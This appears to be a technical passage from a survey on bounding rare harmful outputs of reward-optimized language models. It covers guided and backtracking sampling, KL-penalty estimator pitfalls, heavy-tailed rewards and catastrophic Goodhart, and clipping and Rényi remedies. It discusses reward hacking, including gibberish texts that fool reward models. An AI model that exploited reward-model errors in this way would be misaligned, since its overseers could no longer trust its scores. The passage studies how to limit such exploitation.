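Drawing complete outputs is slow when good ones are rare. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so a system can instead adjust the probabilities at each token. For a partial output y, let V(y) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base's completions of y. The system samples the next token a with probability proportional to P(a | y) V(ya), where ya is y followed by a.

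If V is exact, the result is the exact tilt, because each step multiplies the density ratio by V(ya)/V(y). Over a whole output, these factors cancel to leave the last numerator over the first denominator, which is exp(r/β)/Z.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how much guided sampling can reduce the number of draws. Suppose the base policy writes L random bits and an output passes only if every bit is 1. The density ratio is 2 for each bit and 2ᴸ for the whole output. For 20 bits, rejection sampling needs about a million draws of the whole output, while guided sampling needs about 40 draws of single bits.

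Limiting each token's density ratio is a weak safety measure because the ratios multiply across a response. With a cap of 2 per token, an output's probability can rise from one in a million to certainty in 20 tokens. With a cap of 1.1, this takes 145 tokens. Keeping the probability of a 1,000-token response within a factor of e of its original value requires a cap of 1.001 per token.

With exact values, the range of the final score limits the whole product to exp(Λ), however long the output. Developers usually have to estimate V, for example by fitting a network to the scores of sampled completions, and then the factors no longer cancel. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, each token can add a factor of up to (1 + ε)² relative to the tilt. (In this passage ε is the error in the values, not the optimality gap.) The harm bound becomes

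$$Q(H)\le(1+\varepsilon)^{2L}\,e^{\Lambda}\,p.$$

For errors of 1% and a response of 1,000 tokens, the extra factor is about 440 million.

Clipping the estimates is enough to protect an exact tilt of complete outputs, but it does not solve this problem, because clipped values for partial outputs can still multiply the density ratio by up to exp(Λ) at every token. The estimates also need to be consistent, meaning that each one equals the base's average of the estimates one token later. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up for consistent estimates. A sampler with consistent estimates follows the exact tilt of whatever objective its final values imply, and the basic harm bound applies with the range of that objective.

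Two examples show how inconsistent estimates fail. In the first, the base writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each position, and a sequence passes if it contains no *c*. The estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest symbol is *a*, so the sampler chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. The total variation distance from the target grows with ε√L, where L is the sequence length, until it levels off. With an error of 10% and 100 symbols, the sequence of all *a*'s becomes 105 times as likely as it should be.

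In the other example, the value estimates arrive one step late. The base writes random bits, and the objective is the fraction of 1s, with temperature 1/L. The exact tilt would write a 1 about 73% of the time. The delayed estimate ignores the latest bit, so it is the same for 0 and 1, and the sampler reproduces the base. Its KL-penalized objective is therefore at least 0.1 lower than the exact tilt's at any length. The harm rate stays at p, so the delay hurts performance but not safety.

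### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a sampler that moves at random through the tree of partial outputs and can delete tokens as well as add them. From a partial output y, it adds token a with weight P(a | y) V̂(ya) and deletes the latest token with weight V̂(y), where V̂ is the estimated value. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half, which prevents it from cycling. The method generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

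To see why this corrects the errors, let P(y) be the probability that an output from the base begins with y. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between y and the partial output one token shorter equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to P(y) V̂(y). A complete output x has only this one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to P(x) V̂(x). If the system sets V̂(x) to the exact score exp(r(x)/β) for every complete output, the complete outputs follow the exact tilt, even when V̂ is wrong for partial outputs.

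The main theorem assumes that final scores are exact and that estimated values are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values. After about L²(1 + ε)⁴ ln(1/δ) steps, ignoring other logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)L). If it is, the output distribution is within total variation distance δ of the tilt. Otherwise the system starts again.

An error of δ in total variation adds δ to the harm bound, so δ has to be as small as the harm probability. The number of steps depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 1% to 2.7 in a million takes only about 2.8 times as many steps. The harm rate in the running example is then at most 5.4 in a million.

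Another theorem assumes only that the estimates are accurate on average. It guarantees that most outputs typical of the tilted policy are not much less likely under VGB. This is useful for finding good answers, but a harm guarantee needs a limit on how much more likely VGB can make an output.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete output to save time, and they note that this can bias the results. The density ratio still has a limit. Treat each link in the tree as an electrical conductor with conductance P(y) V̂(y). The probability that the walk first finishes at x is at most the conductance of x's link, divided by the total conductance between the start and all complete outputs. Sending a unit current down the tree in proportion to the tilted probabilities shows that this total is at least Z/((1 + ε)L). Hence

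$$Q(H)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L\,T(H).$$

The harm bound now grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 10%, the running example has a harm rate of at most 0.3%. The same argument limits the average number of moves to a multiple of L².

The main test with a language model used strings of nested brackets. A small model trained mostly on square brackets had to complete a string that began with round ones, and only 2.8% of its completions were valid. Guided sampling without backtracking raised this to 58%. VGB raised it to 93% with similar variety, but took 393 steps per string instead of 17. Picking the best of 32 candidates for each bracket reached 92.6% but produced only one distinct valid string. In a separate comparison on 12 starting strings, VGB was closer to the target distribution than guided sampling for all 12.

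In writing tests for a Python function, VGB was better at matching the target's distribution of test lengths but no better at matching the types of data in them. A version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the bracket task to 78 steps and reached 96% validity, but lost the advantage in matching the target. None of these experiments measured the largest density ratio.

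### Reinforcement learning and the reversed penalty

Reinforcement learning moves computation from sampling to training, so the trained policy needs only one draw per answer. The KL penalty is usually meant to make that policy approximate the exponentially tilted policy, but implementations of the penalty often optimize a different objective.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to how programs estimate the divergence. For an output x drawn from the current policy Q, the plain estimate is ln(Q(x)/P(x)). A popular alternative with less random variation, known as k3, is

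$$\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}+\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1.$$

Both estimates average to KL(Q‖P). Many programs put one of them in the training loss and differentiate it automatically. But changing Q affects the average by changing both the estimate for each output and how often each output occurs, and differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

The plain estimate leaves only the average gradient of ln Q under Q, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the program adds noise but no penalty. In k3, the gradient of the extra term P/Q averages to the gradient of KL(P‖Q), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. Half the square of the log ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient.

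Tang and Munos found such implementations in widely used open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that k3 is the most commonly used of these estimates.

The reversed penalty has its own exact optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

$$Q(x)=\frac{\beta\,P(x)}{\lambda-r(x)},$$

where the constant λ lies above the highest score and makes the probabilities add up to one. They tested this on a problem with 100 possible outputs and randomly chosen scores. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the exact tilt, and more closely as the number of samples per update increased. With k3, it did not get closer to the tilt and settled near the reversed optimum instead.

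The worst objective for harm again gives the top score to H and the bottom score to everything else. Substituting this into the formula and eliminating λ leaves

$$Q(H)-p=\Lambda\,Q(H)\,\bigl(1-Q(H)\bigr).$$

At Λ = 1 this simplifies to a harm rate of Q(H) = √p. In the running example that is one in a thousand, about 370 times the bound for the exact tilt. For Λ above 1 and a rare harm, the harm rate is about 1 − 1/Λ, however small p is. For Λ below 1 it is about p/(1 − Λ). The table shows the worst cases for a base harm rate of one in a million.

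| Λ | Exact tilt | Optimum of the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.99999 | 0.96 |

The jump near Λ = 1 occurs because the reversed penalty, KL(P‖Q), is an average over the base policy's outputs, so it is large when the new policy gives little probability to outputs that are common under the base. Moving half of all probability onto a harmful output makes the penalty about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether that output had a base probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A very safe base therefore gives no protection once Λ is above 1.

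As with the tilt, the actual scores may allow a better bound. Multiplying the formula by λ − r(x) and adding up over all outputs shows that λ equals the policy's mean score plus β. The largest density ratio at the optimum is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{1-(r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_Q[r])/\beta}.$$

If the base's scores are spread evenly in the running example, this is 1.72, compared with 1.58 for the exact tilt. Pass/fail scoring also limits the harm, because every passing output has the same density ratio. If the base passes 10% of the time, that ratio cannot exceed 10 under either penalty. The danger is greatest when top scores are almost as rare as the harm.

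The mistake may not show up in ordinary training curves. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, which they attribute to the policy staying close to the base. But when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from its target, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while k3 made little progress.

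The closed form describes a single choice among outputs, but language-model training usually applies the penalty at each token. Tang and Munos show that summing k3 losses over tokens drawn from the current policy does not give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so neither column of the table is a guarantee in that case.

Even a correct token-level gradient is incomplete, because it ignores how an early token affects later penalties by changing which later tokens are likely. Yao and colleagues account for this effect by adding the log ratios of all later tokens to each token's penalty. They report better results on mathematics problems with a larger model, and less drift from the base model.

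Yao and colleagues also show that GRPO changes the objective by rescaling rewards. With pass/fail rewards, it in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √μ instead of the pass rate μ. This objective still depends only on the pass rate, so an exact optimum with a correct KL penalty would raise the probability of every passing output by the same factor. The harm rate would then be at most p divided by the base's pass rate, but the temperature in the settings file would not give the right Λ.

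The guarantees for tilted policies don't apply to current training recipes that omit the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy that always returns the same harmful output is optimal under pass/fail scoring if that output passes. A run that differentiates the plain KL estimate also counts as having no penalty, even if its settings list a positive β.

A developer can restore a limit on the density ratio by rejecting some of such a model's samples. The system draws x from the trained policy Q, accepts it with probability min(1, cP(x)/Q(x)) for a chosen constant c, and otherwise tries again. If it accepts a fraction A of its draws, the harm rate is at most cp/A, where p is the harm rate under P. If p is one in a million, c is 10 and half the draws are accepted, the limit is 20 in a million. The method requires computing the probability of each full response under both models. It becomes impractical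 when training has moved the policy so far that nearly every response has a large density ratio.

### Bounds and costs

The table compares the procedures for a base harm rate of one in a million, an objective range of 1 and a temperature of 1. L is the number of tokens, and ε is the relative error in the estimated values. The examples for estimated values use 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 10%.

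| Procedure | Bound on the harm rate | Example | Cost per answer | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | exp(Λ) × p, or p × average draws | 2.7 in a million | At most exp(Λ) draws on average | A known cap on the scores |
| Best-of-n | np | 4 in a million for n = 4 | n draws | Returns a base sample unchanged |
| Soft best-of-n | np/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−Λ)) | 1.9 in a million for n = 4 | n draws | Scores within the stated range |
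| Quantilizer | p/q | 10 in a million for q = 0.1 | 1/q draws on average | A correct cutoff for the top fraction q |
| Token by token, exact values | exp(Λ) × p | 2.7 in a million | Largest token ratio × L draws | Exact value of every partial output |
| Token by token, estimated values | (1 + ε)²ᴸ exp(Λ) × p | No useful bound | Largest token ratio × L draws | Errors within ε everywhere |
| Backtracking, first complete output | (1 + ε)L exp(Λ) × p | 0.3% | Order of L² moves | Exact final scores, errors within ε |
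| Backtracking, full number of steps | exp(Λ) × p + δ | 5.4 in a million for δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Order of L³ ln(1/δ) moves, including restarts | Exact final scores, errors within ε |
| Reinforcement learning, correct KL gradient | KL worst case around the tilt | 1,800 in a million for an optimality gap of 0.01 | One draw after training | A certified optimality gap |
| Reinforcement learning, reversed penalty | √p at Λ = 1, about 1 − 1/Λ above it | 1,000 in a million | One draw after training | A single choice, exact optimum |
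| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | None | Up to 100% | One draw after training | None |

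## Handling objectives with no upper bound

A learned reward model usually has no highest score, because developers typically build one by putting a linear layer on top of a language model, and a linear layer's output has no limit (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*). The range-to-temperature ratio Λ is then infinite, and so is the bound exp(Λ) × p.

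When scores have no upper bound, an exact tilt may still exist, and its harm rate may still have a useful bound. The first check is whether Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base distribution, is finite. If Z is infinite, no constant makes the tilted probabilities add up to one, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. Capping the scores at a level M shows why. The exact tilt for the capped scores has a value under the original objective of at least β times the logarithm of Z computed with those scores, and this bound grows without limit as M rises. Training then has no optimum to approach, so the policy it produces depends on when it stops.

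Whether the normalizing constant Z is finite depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. With Gaussian scores, Z is finite at every temperature. With exponential tails, it is finite only above a certain temperature, and with heavy tails it is never finite. Sampling alone cannot show whether Z is finite, because the average over any finite sample is finite even when Z is not.

When the tilt exists, its density ratio to the base rises with the score, so among all harm events with base probability p, the set of highest-scoring outputs gains the most probability. Anyone who knows the distribution of the base's scores can therefore calculate the worst case exactly.

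### Gaussian scores

Suppose the base's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises their mean by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The tilt's KL divergence from the base is K = σ²/(2β²). With σ = 0.5 and the running example's temperature of 1, K is 0.125 nats.

The density ratio u = T/P now has no maximum, but its powers still have finite averages. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

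$$D_\alpha(T\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[u^\alpha\right].$$

The Rényi divergence D_α never decreases as α grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its limits as the KL divergence when α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio when α goes to infinity. For the Gaussian tilt, D_α is αK, where K is the KL divergence.

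Hölder's inequality turns this into a harm bound. It separates the average of u over H into a part that depends on u and a part that depends on p:

$$T(H)=\mathbb{E}_P[u\,\mathbf 1_H]\le\left(\mathbb{E}_P[u^\alpha]\right)^{1/\alpha}p^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

Substituting D_α = αK gives

$$T(H)\le\exp\!\left((\alpha-1)K-\left(1-\tfrac1\alpha\right)\ln\tfrac1p\right).$$

This holds for every α above 1. The right-hand side is smallest at α = √(ln(1/p)/K), which gives

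$$T(H)\le\exp\!\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}-\sqrt K\right)^2\right)$$

whenever K is below ln(1/p). For K = 0.125 and a base harm rate of one in a million, the bound is 12 in a million.

The exact worst case is slightly lower. The top millionth of a Gaussian starts 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The tilt moves the mean up by half a standard deviation, so the same outputs start 4.25 standard deviations above the new mean and have a probability of 10.5 in a million. The table extends the comparison to lower temperatures, with σ fixed at 0.5. Its last column gives the worst case when only the divergence is known.

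| Temperature β | K (nats) | Hölder bound | Exact worst case for the tilt | Worst case for any policy within K nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.45 × 10⁻² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻² |
| 0.2 | 3.125 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

When scores are Gaussian rather than bounded, selection can multiply the harm rate by an ever larger factor as the harm gets rarer, because rarer events can have higher scores. At temperature 1, the Hölder bound is 12 times the base rate for a one-in-a-million harm and 22 times for a one-in-a-billion harm.

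Real scores are never exactly Gaussian, but the argument needs only a thin upper tail. Suppose that, for every positive λ, the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(r − mean)) is at most λ²σ²/2. Scores of this kind are called sub-Gaussian. Since Z is at least exp(mean/β), the same steps give

$$T(H)\le p\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}\right)$$

as long as σ/β is at most √(2 ln(1/p)). In the example this is 14 in a million, which is little worse than the Gaussian bound.

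Mroueh uses the sub-Gaussian condition to bound the mean score instead. No policy within K nats of the base can raise the mean by more than σ√(2K), and the Gaussian tilt attains this bound. For sub-gamma scores, whose tails can be as heavy as exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to K. These results cover every policy within K nats of the base, whereas the harm bound above covers only the tilt. A policy within 0.125 nats of the base can satisfy Mroueh's bound on the mean score and still cause harm 1.45% of the time.

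### Exponential tails

Now suppose that a base output scores above t with probability exp(−θt), for every t ≥ 0. The average of exp(r/β) is finite only if θ exceeds 1/β, so the tilt exists only at temperatures above 1/θ. The tilted scores are again exponential, with the lower rate θ − 1/β. The top-scoring set with base probability p consists of the scores above ln(1/p)/θ, and its tilted probability gives

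$$T(H)\le p^{\,1-1/(\beta\theta)}.$$

With θ = 2, the scores have the same standard deviation as in the Gaussian example. At temperature 1, the exponent is one half, so a harm rate of one in a million can rise to one in a thousand, about 95 times the Gaussian worst case. At temperature 0.6, the harm rate can reach 10%, and at 0.5 or below, the tilted policy does not exist.

A safer base policy also helps less than with a bounded objective. At temperature 1, making the base policy a million times safer lowers the worst-case harm by a factor of only a thousand.

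At the temperatures common in published training runs, it is a strong assumption that the tilted policy exists at all. At β = 0.04, θ must exceed 25, so the probability of exceeding a given score must at least halve each time that score rises by 0.028 points.

The next table compares the tails at equal divergence. Each tilt uses temperature 1 and lies within 0.125 nats of the base, which has a harm rate of one in a million.

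| What is known about the policy | Largest harm rate |
|---|---|
| Exact tilt, scores within a range of 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact tilt, Gaussian scores with σ = 0.5 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact tilt, exponential scores with θ = 2.7 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only the KL limit | 1.45 × 10⁻² |

These differences shrink when the policy is only nearly optimal. With an optimality gap of 0.01 at temperature 1, the worst case is 1,800 in a million when scores lie in a range of 1, and about 2,300 in a million in the Gaussian example. Most of the permitted harm then comes from the gap, so the shape of the tail matters much less.

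### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

If an objective is heavy-tailed, the tilt doesn't exist at any temperature. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) proves that a KL limit doesn't bound the mean score on such an objective, because policies can have an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. It gives the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t, and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The mean score rises by about c or more, since a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t. The divergence is at most about

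$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)},$$

where F(t) is the base probability of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail it settles at cθ, and for a Gaussian tail it grows without limit.

For example, suppose every base output scores at least 1 and scores above t with probability t⁻³. The mean score is then 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, outputs scoring above t, which together have a base probability of one in a trillion, now appear once in a thousand answers. The mean rises to about 16.5, while the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Raising t to 1,000,000 leaves the mean the same but reduces the divergence to 0.0003 nats.

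The result also holds for language models because the score depends only on the finished text. The construction rescales the probability of each complete response according to its score, and suitable token probabilities reproduce the rescaled distribution.

Kwa and colleagues study utility, and write the score as true utility plus an error. If utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy close to the base in KL divergence has nearly the base's average utility, although its score may be enormous. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They do not claim that training must produce such a policy, since many other families of policies also have high scores and the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

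A second theorem gives conditions under which optimization works. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimum's average utility grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero. (The tails must also be thinner than exponential, or the optimum ceases to exist on the way.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper gives an example where it fails. Utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But nearly all extreme scores come from errors on outputs with utility between −1 and 1, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise average utility much above 1.

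Neither theorem bounds the probability of a harm event. The construction is the same two-part distribution that attains the worst case within a KL limit, with the high-scoring outputs in the role of H. That worst case does not depend on the scores, so a heavy tail cannot make it worse, but it changes how much an optimizer gains by moving to that distribution.

If the harmful outputs in the power-law example are the top one in a million, they score above 100. A policy that produces them 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.08 nats, and its mean score doubles from 1.5 to about 3. With Gaussian scores and σ = 0.5, producing the top millionth 1% of the time raises the mean by only 0.025. The exponential tilt with the same divergence raises it by 0.20, so optimizing the mean score would lead to the tilt, which is far safer.

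If 1 in 100 outputs were harmful and each lowered utility by one point, average utility would fall by only 0.01, and the other 99 answers would look normal. The scores themselves are more revealing, but only if the extreme outputs occur during training and someone looks at the outliers.

### Measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly Gaussian, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

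They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that output the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base, and its mean score would be only about 0.02 higher. They concluded that the models were consistent with light tails, but noted that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to search exhaustively.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) shows 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts were not Gaussian and had a longer tail on the low side.

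*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a wider spread. When they do, and scores are Gaussian, picking the highest-scoring response favours incorrect answers once the number of samples is large enough.

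The exact tilt has the same weakness. Suppose harmful outputs have Gaussian scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and harmless ones have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Tilting changes the log-odds of harm by

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

As the temperature falls, the second term dominates. Suppose harmful outputs score one point lower on average than harmless ones, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 rather than the harmless outputs' 1. Selection at temperature 1 then reduces the odds of harm by about 30%, but selection at temperature 0.25 multiplies them by about 400.

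"Heavy tail" has more than one meaning. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy if many responses score close to 1. This case is favourable for a harm guarantee because, when top scores are common, Z is large and no output's probability can grow much.

Estimates of tail weight are also fragile. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated a tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law, from toxicity scores for the outputs of four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts if the estimate uses the top 5% of scores. The estimates also depended on the scale of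 the scores. Fits to the original scores, which were probabilities, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails, while fits to the log-odds gave indices of −0.18 to 0.

The conversion also matters for a tilt. The same classifier gives a bounded objective if the developer trains on its probability, which cannot exceed 1, and an unbounded objective if the developer trains on its log-odds, which have no limit.

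None of these samples includes the outputs that determine the bound for a one-in-a-million harm. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 0.5, except that one output in a million scores 20. A sample of 5,000 would miss that output 99.5% of the time, and a Gaussian would then fit the sample well. Yet at temperature 1, the exact tilt would give that output a probability of 99.8%. We can therefore rely on the Gaussian harm bound only if we have reason to believe that the fitted curve still holds far beyond the data.

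### Finite outputs

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so every objective is formally bounded and every tilt exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over the scores it can take and those scores get large enough.

The formal maximum rarely gives a useful bound, because nobody knows it and it can be far above ordinary scores. For example, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports meaningless texts that score about 44 on average under a leading reward model, while good reference answers score about 17. At temperature 1, that difference alone makes exp(Λ) larger than 10¹¹.

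A finite maximum does not make the tilt itself safe either. Suppose the power-law distribution of scores above ends at 50 because no output scores higher. At temperature 1, the tilted policy puts 99.99% of its probability on scores above 40, which the base policy produces less than once in 100,000 answers. If the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring one in a million of the base policy's answers, the tilted policy produces them more than 80% of the time.

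### Clipping and squashing the objective

A developer can impose a maximum by clipping the objective, which replaces every score above a chosen level M with M. The tilted policy for the clipped objective exists at every temperature β, and its density ratio to the base policy is at most exp((M − m)/β), where m is the base policy's mean clipped score. Very low scores don't need a limit, although they lower m and so loosen this bound.

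If the tail is light, clipping can preserve most of the tilt's gain in mean score. In the Gaussian example with mean 0 and σ = 0.5, a cap at 1 affects the top 2.3% of base outputs. It lowers the worst-case harm rate from 10.5 to 2.4 in a million and reduces the gain in mean score from 0.25 to 0.236.

The trade-off is steeper for the exponential example with θ = 2. Capping the top 1% of scores reduces the worst case from 1,000 in a million to 5.3 in a million, but it also reduces the gain in mean score from 0.50 to 0.35.

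The drawback of clipping is greatest when the extreme scores are genuine. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares and earns a reward equal to its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, so it has no reason to prefer a smaller one. In other settings the drawback is small, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

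Squashing applies a smooth bounded function that keeps the order of the scores but compresses the differences near the top. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several versions on a two-billion-parameter model. Their method subtracts the score of a reference response and applies a sigmoid, so the result lies between 0 and 1. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before, adjusting for length.

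| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, which has an upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% |

A limit based on the mean and standard deviation of the scores can rise as the scores rise, so it may not hold the objective down over a whole run. This could explain why clipping failed even though a fixed ceiling on the score reduced reward hacking in another of the paper's experiments. A harm guarantee requires a limit that the developer fixes in advance.

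Fu and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1. With the sigmoid and a base harm rate of one in a million, the harm bound is 2.2% for a coefficient of 0.1 but exceeds 100% for 0.01. Their experiments measured answer quality, not rare harms.

Clipping does not remove the effect of incomplete training. In the Gaussian example, an optimality gap of 0.01 still allows a harm rate of about 1,800 in a million after clipping, compared with 2,300 before.

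### Capping the density ratio

Another remedy is to cap the density ratio at some number C without changing the objective, as best-of-n sampling and quantilizers do automatically. The harm rate is then at most C × p, regardless of the scores.

For the exact optimum, this is clipping in another form. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective under the cap gives

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=\min\!\left(C,\;e^{(r(x)-\lambda)/\beta}\right),$$

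where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact tilt of the objective clipped at λ + β ln C. The difference lies in what the developer chooses. With a clipping level, the harm bound depends on the base's scores for each prompt. With a cap on the ratio, the harm bound is the same for every prompt and the clipping level adjusts.

The cap also rules out catastrophic Goodhart if the base's mean score is finite. No policy under the cap can have a higher mean score than the top 1/C of the base's outputs. In the power-law example with C = 10, this limit is 3.2, whereas a KL limit allows any mean. As before, the drawback is that the cap is hard to enforce on complete responses once training has moved the policy far from the base.

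A limit on the Rényi divergence is less strict. By Hölder's inequality, every policy with D_α(Q‖P) at most ρ satisfies

$$Q(H)\le\left(e^{\rho}p\right)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

For a Rényi divergence limit of ρ = 0.125 and a base harm rate of one in a million, the policy's harm rate is at most 35 in a million at order 4 and 4.5 in a million at order 10. This bound applies to any policy within the limit, even one trained on a heavy-tailed objective.

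Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the policy with the highest mean score under such a limit. If the limit rules out a policy that produces only top-scoring outputs, the optimal policy's density ratio to the base is proportional to (r − t)^{1/(α−1)} for scores above a threshold t, and zero below it. The ratio grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially, and at order 2 the growth is linear, as under a chi-squared penalty. The result requires |r|^{α/(α−1)} to have a finite mean under the base. The power-law example meets this condition at every order above 1.5.

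They also tested Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Since ordinary reward models appear to be light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They scored the results with a second, stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, these second scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off.

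Raising scores to a high power also changes their scale, so a score of 2 becomes 256 at the power 8. With the temperature fixed at 1, some of the collapse could come from stronger selection rather than heavier tails. A version that added heavy-tailed noise to the scores showed the same pattern, so the power transformation alone is less likely to explain the result. The experiments did not measure the rate of any rare harm. To use the Rényi harm bound, a developer would still have to show that the trained policy stays within the limit, because a penalty in the training objective does not guarantee it.

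## Extending the bound to sequences of decisions with random outcomes

An agent that calls tools makes many choices and sees the result of each one before making the next. These results can be random, as when a web page fails to load or a user replies in an unexpected way. Training can change the agent's action probabilities but not the probabilities of these outcomes, so the bound of exp(Λ) × p can fail even at the exact optimum.

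### Text generation

Writing text is also a sequence of choices, but all the randomness comes from the model itself. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, treat the prompt as the starting state, each token as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the current state. Adding a token to a given text has only one possible result. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and the log density ratios of the tokens add up to that of the whole response. Summing the KL penalty over tokens gives the same objective as a single choice among complete responses, so the optimum is the exact tilt. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, every response x satisfies

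$$\frac{Q^*(x)}{P(x)}\le e^{R/\beta},$$

where Q* is the optimal policy's distribution.

This is the basic harm bound with Λ = R/β. It does not depend on the length of the response, as long as R limits the total reward rather than the reward per token. If each of 1,000 tokens could earn a reward of up to 1, Λ at temperature 1 would be 1,000 and the bound would be useless.

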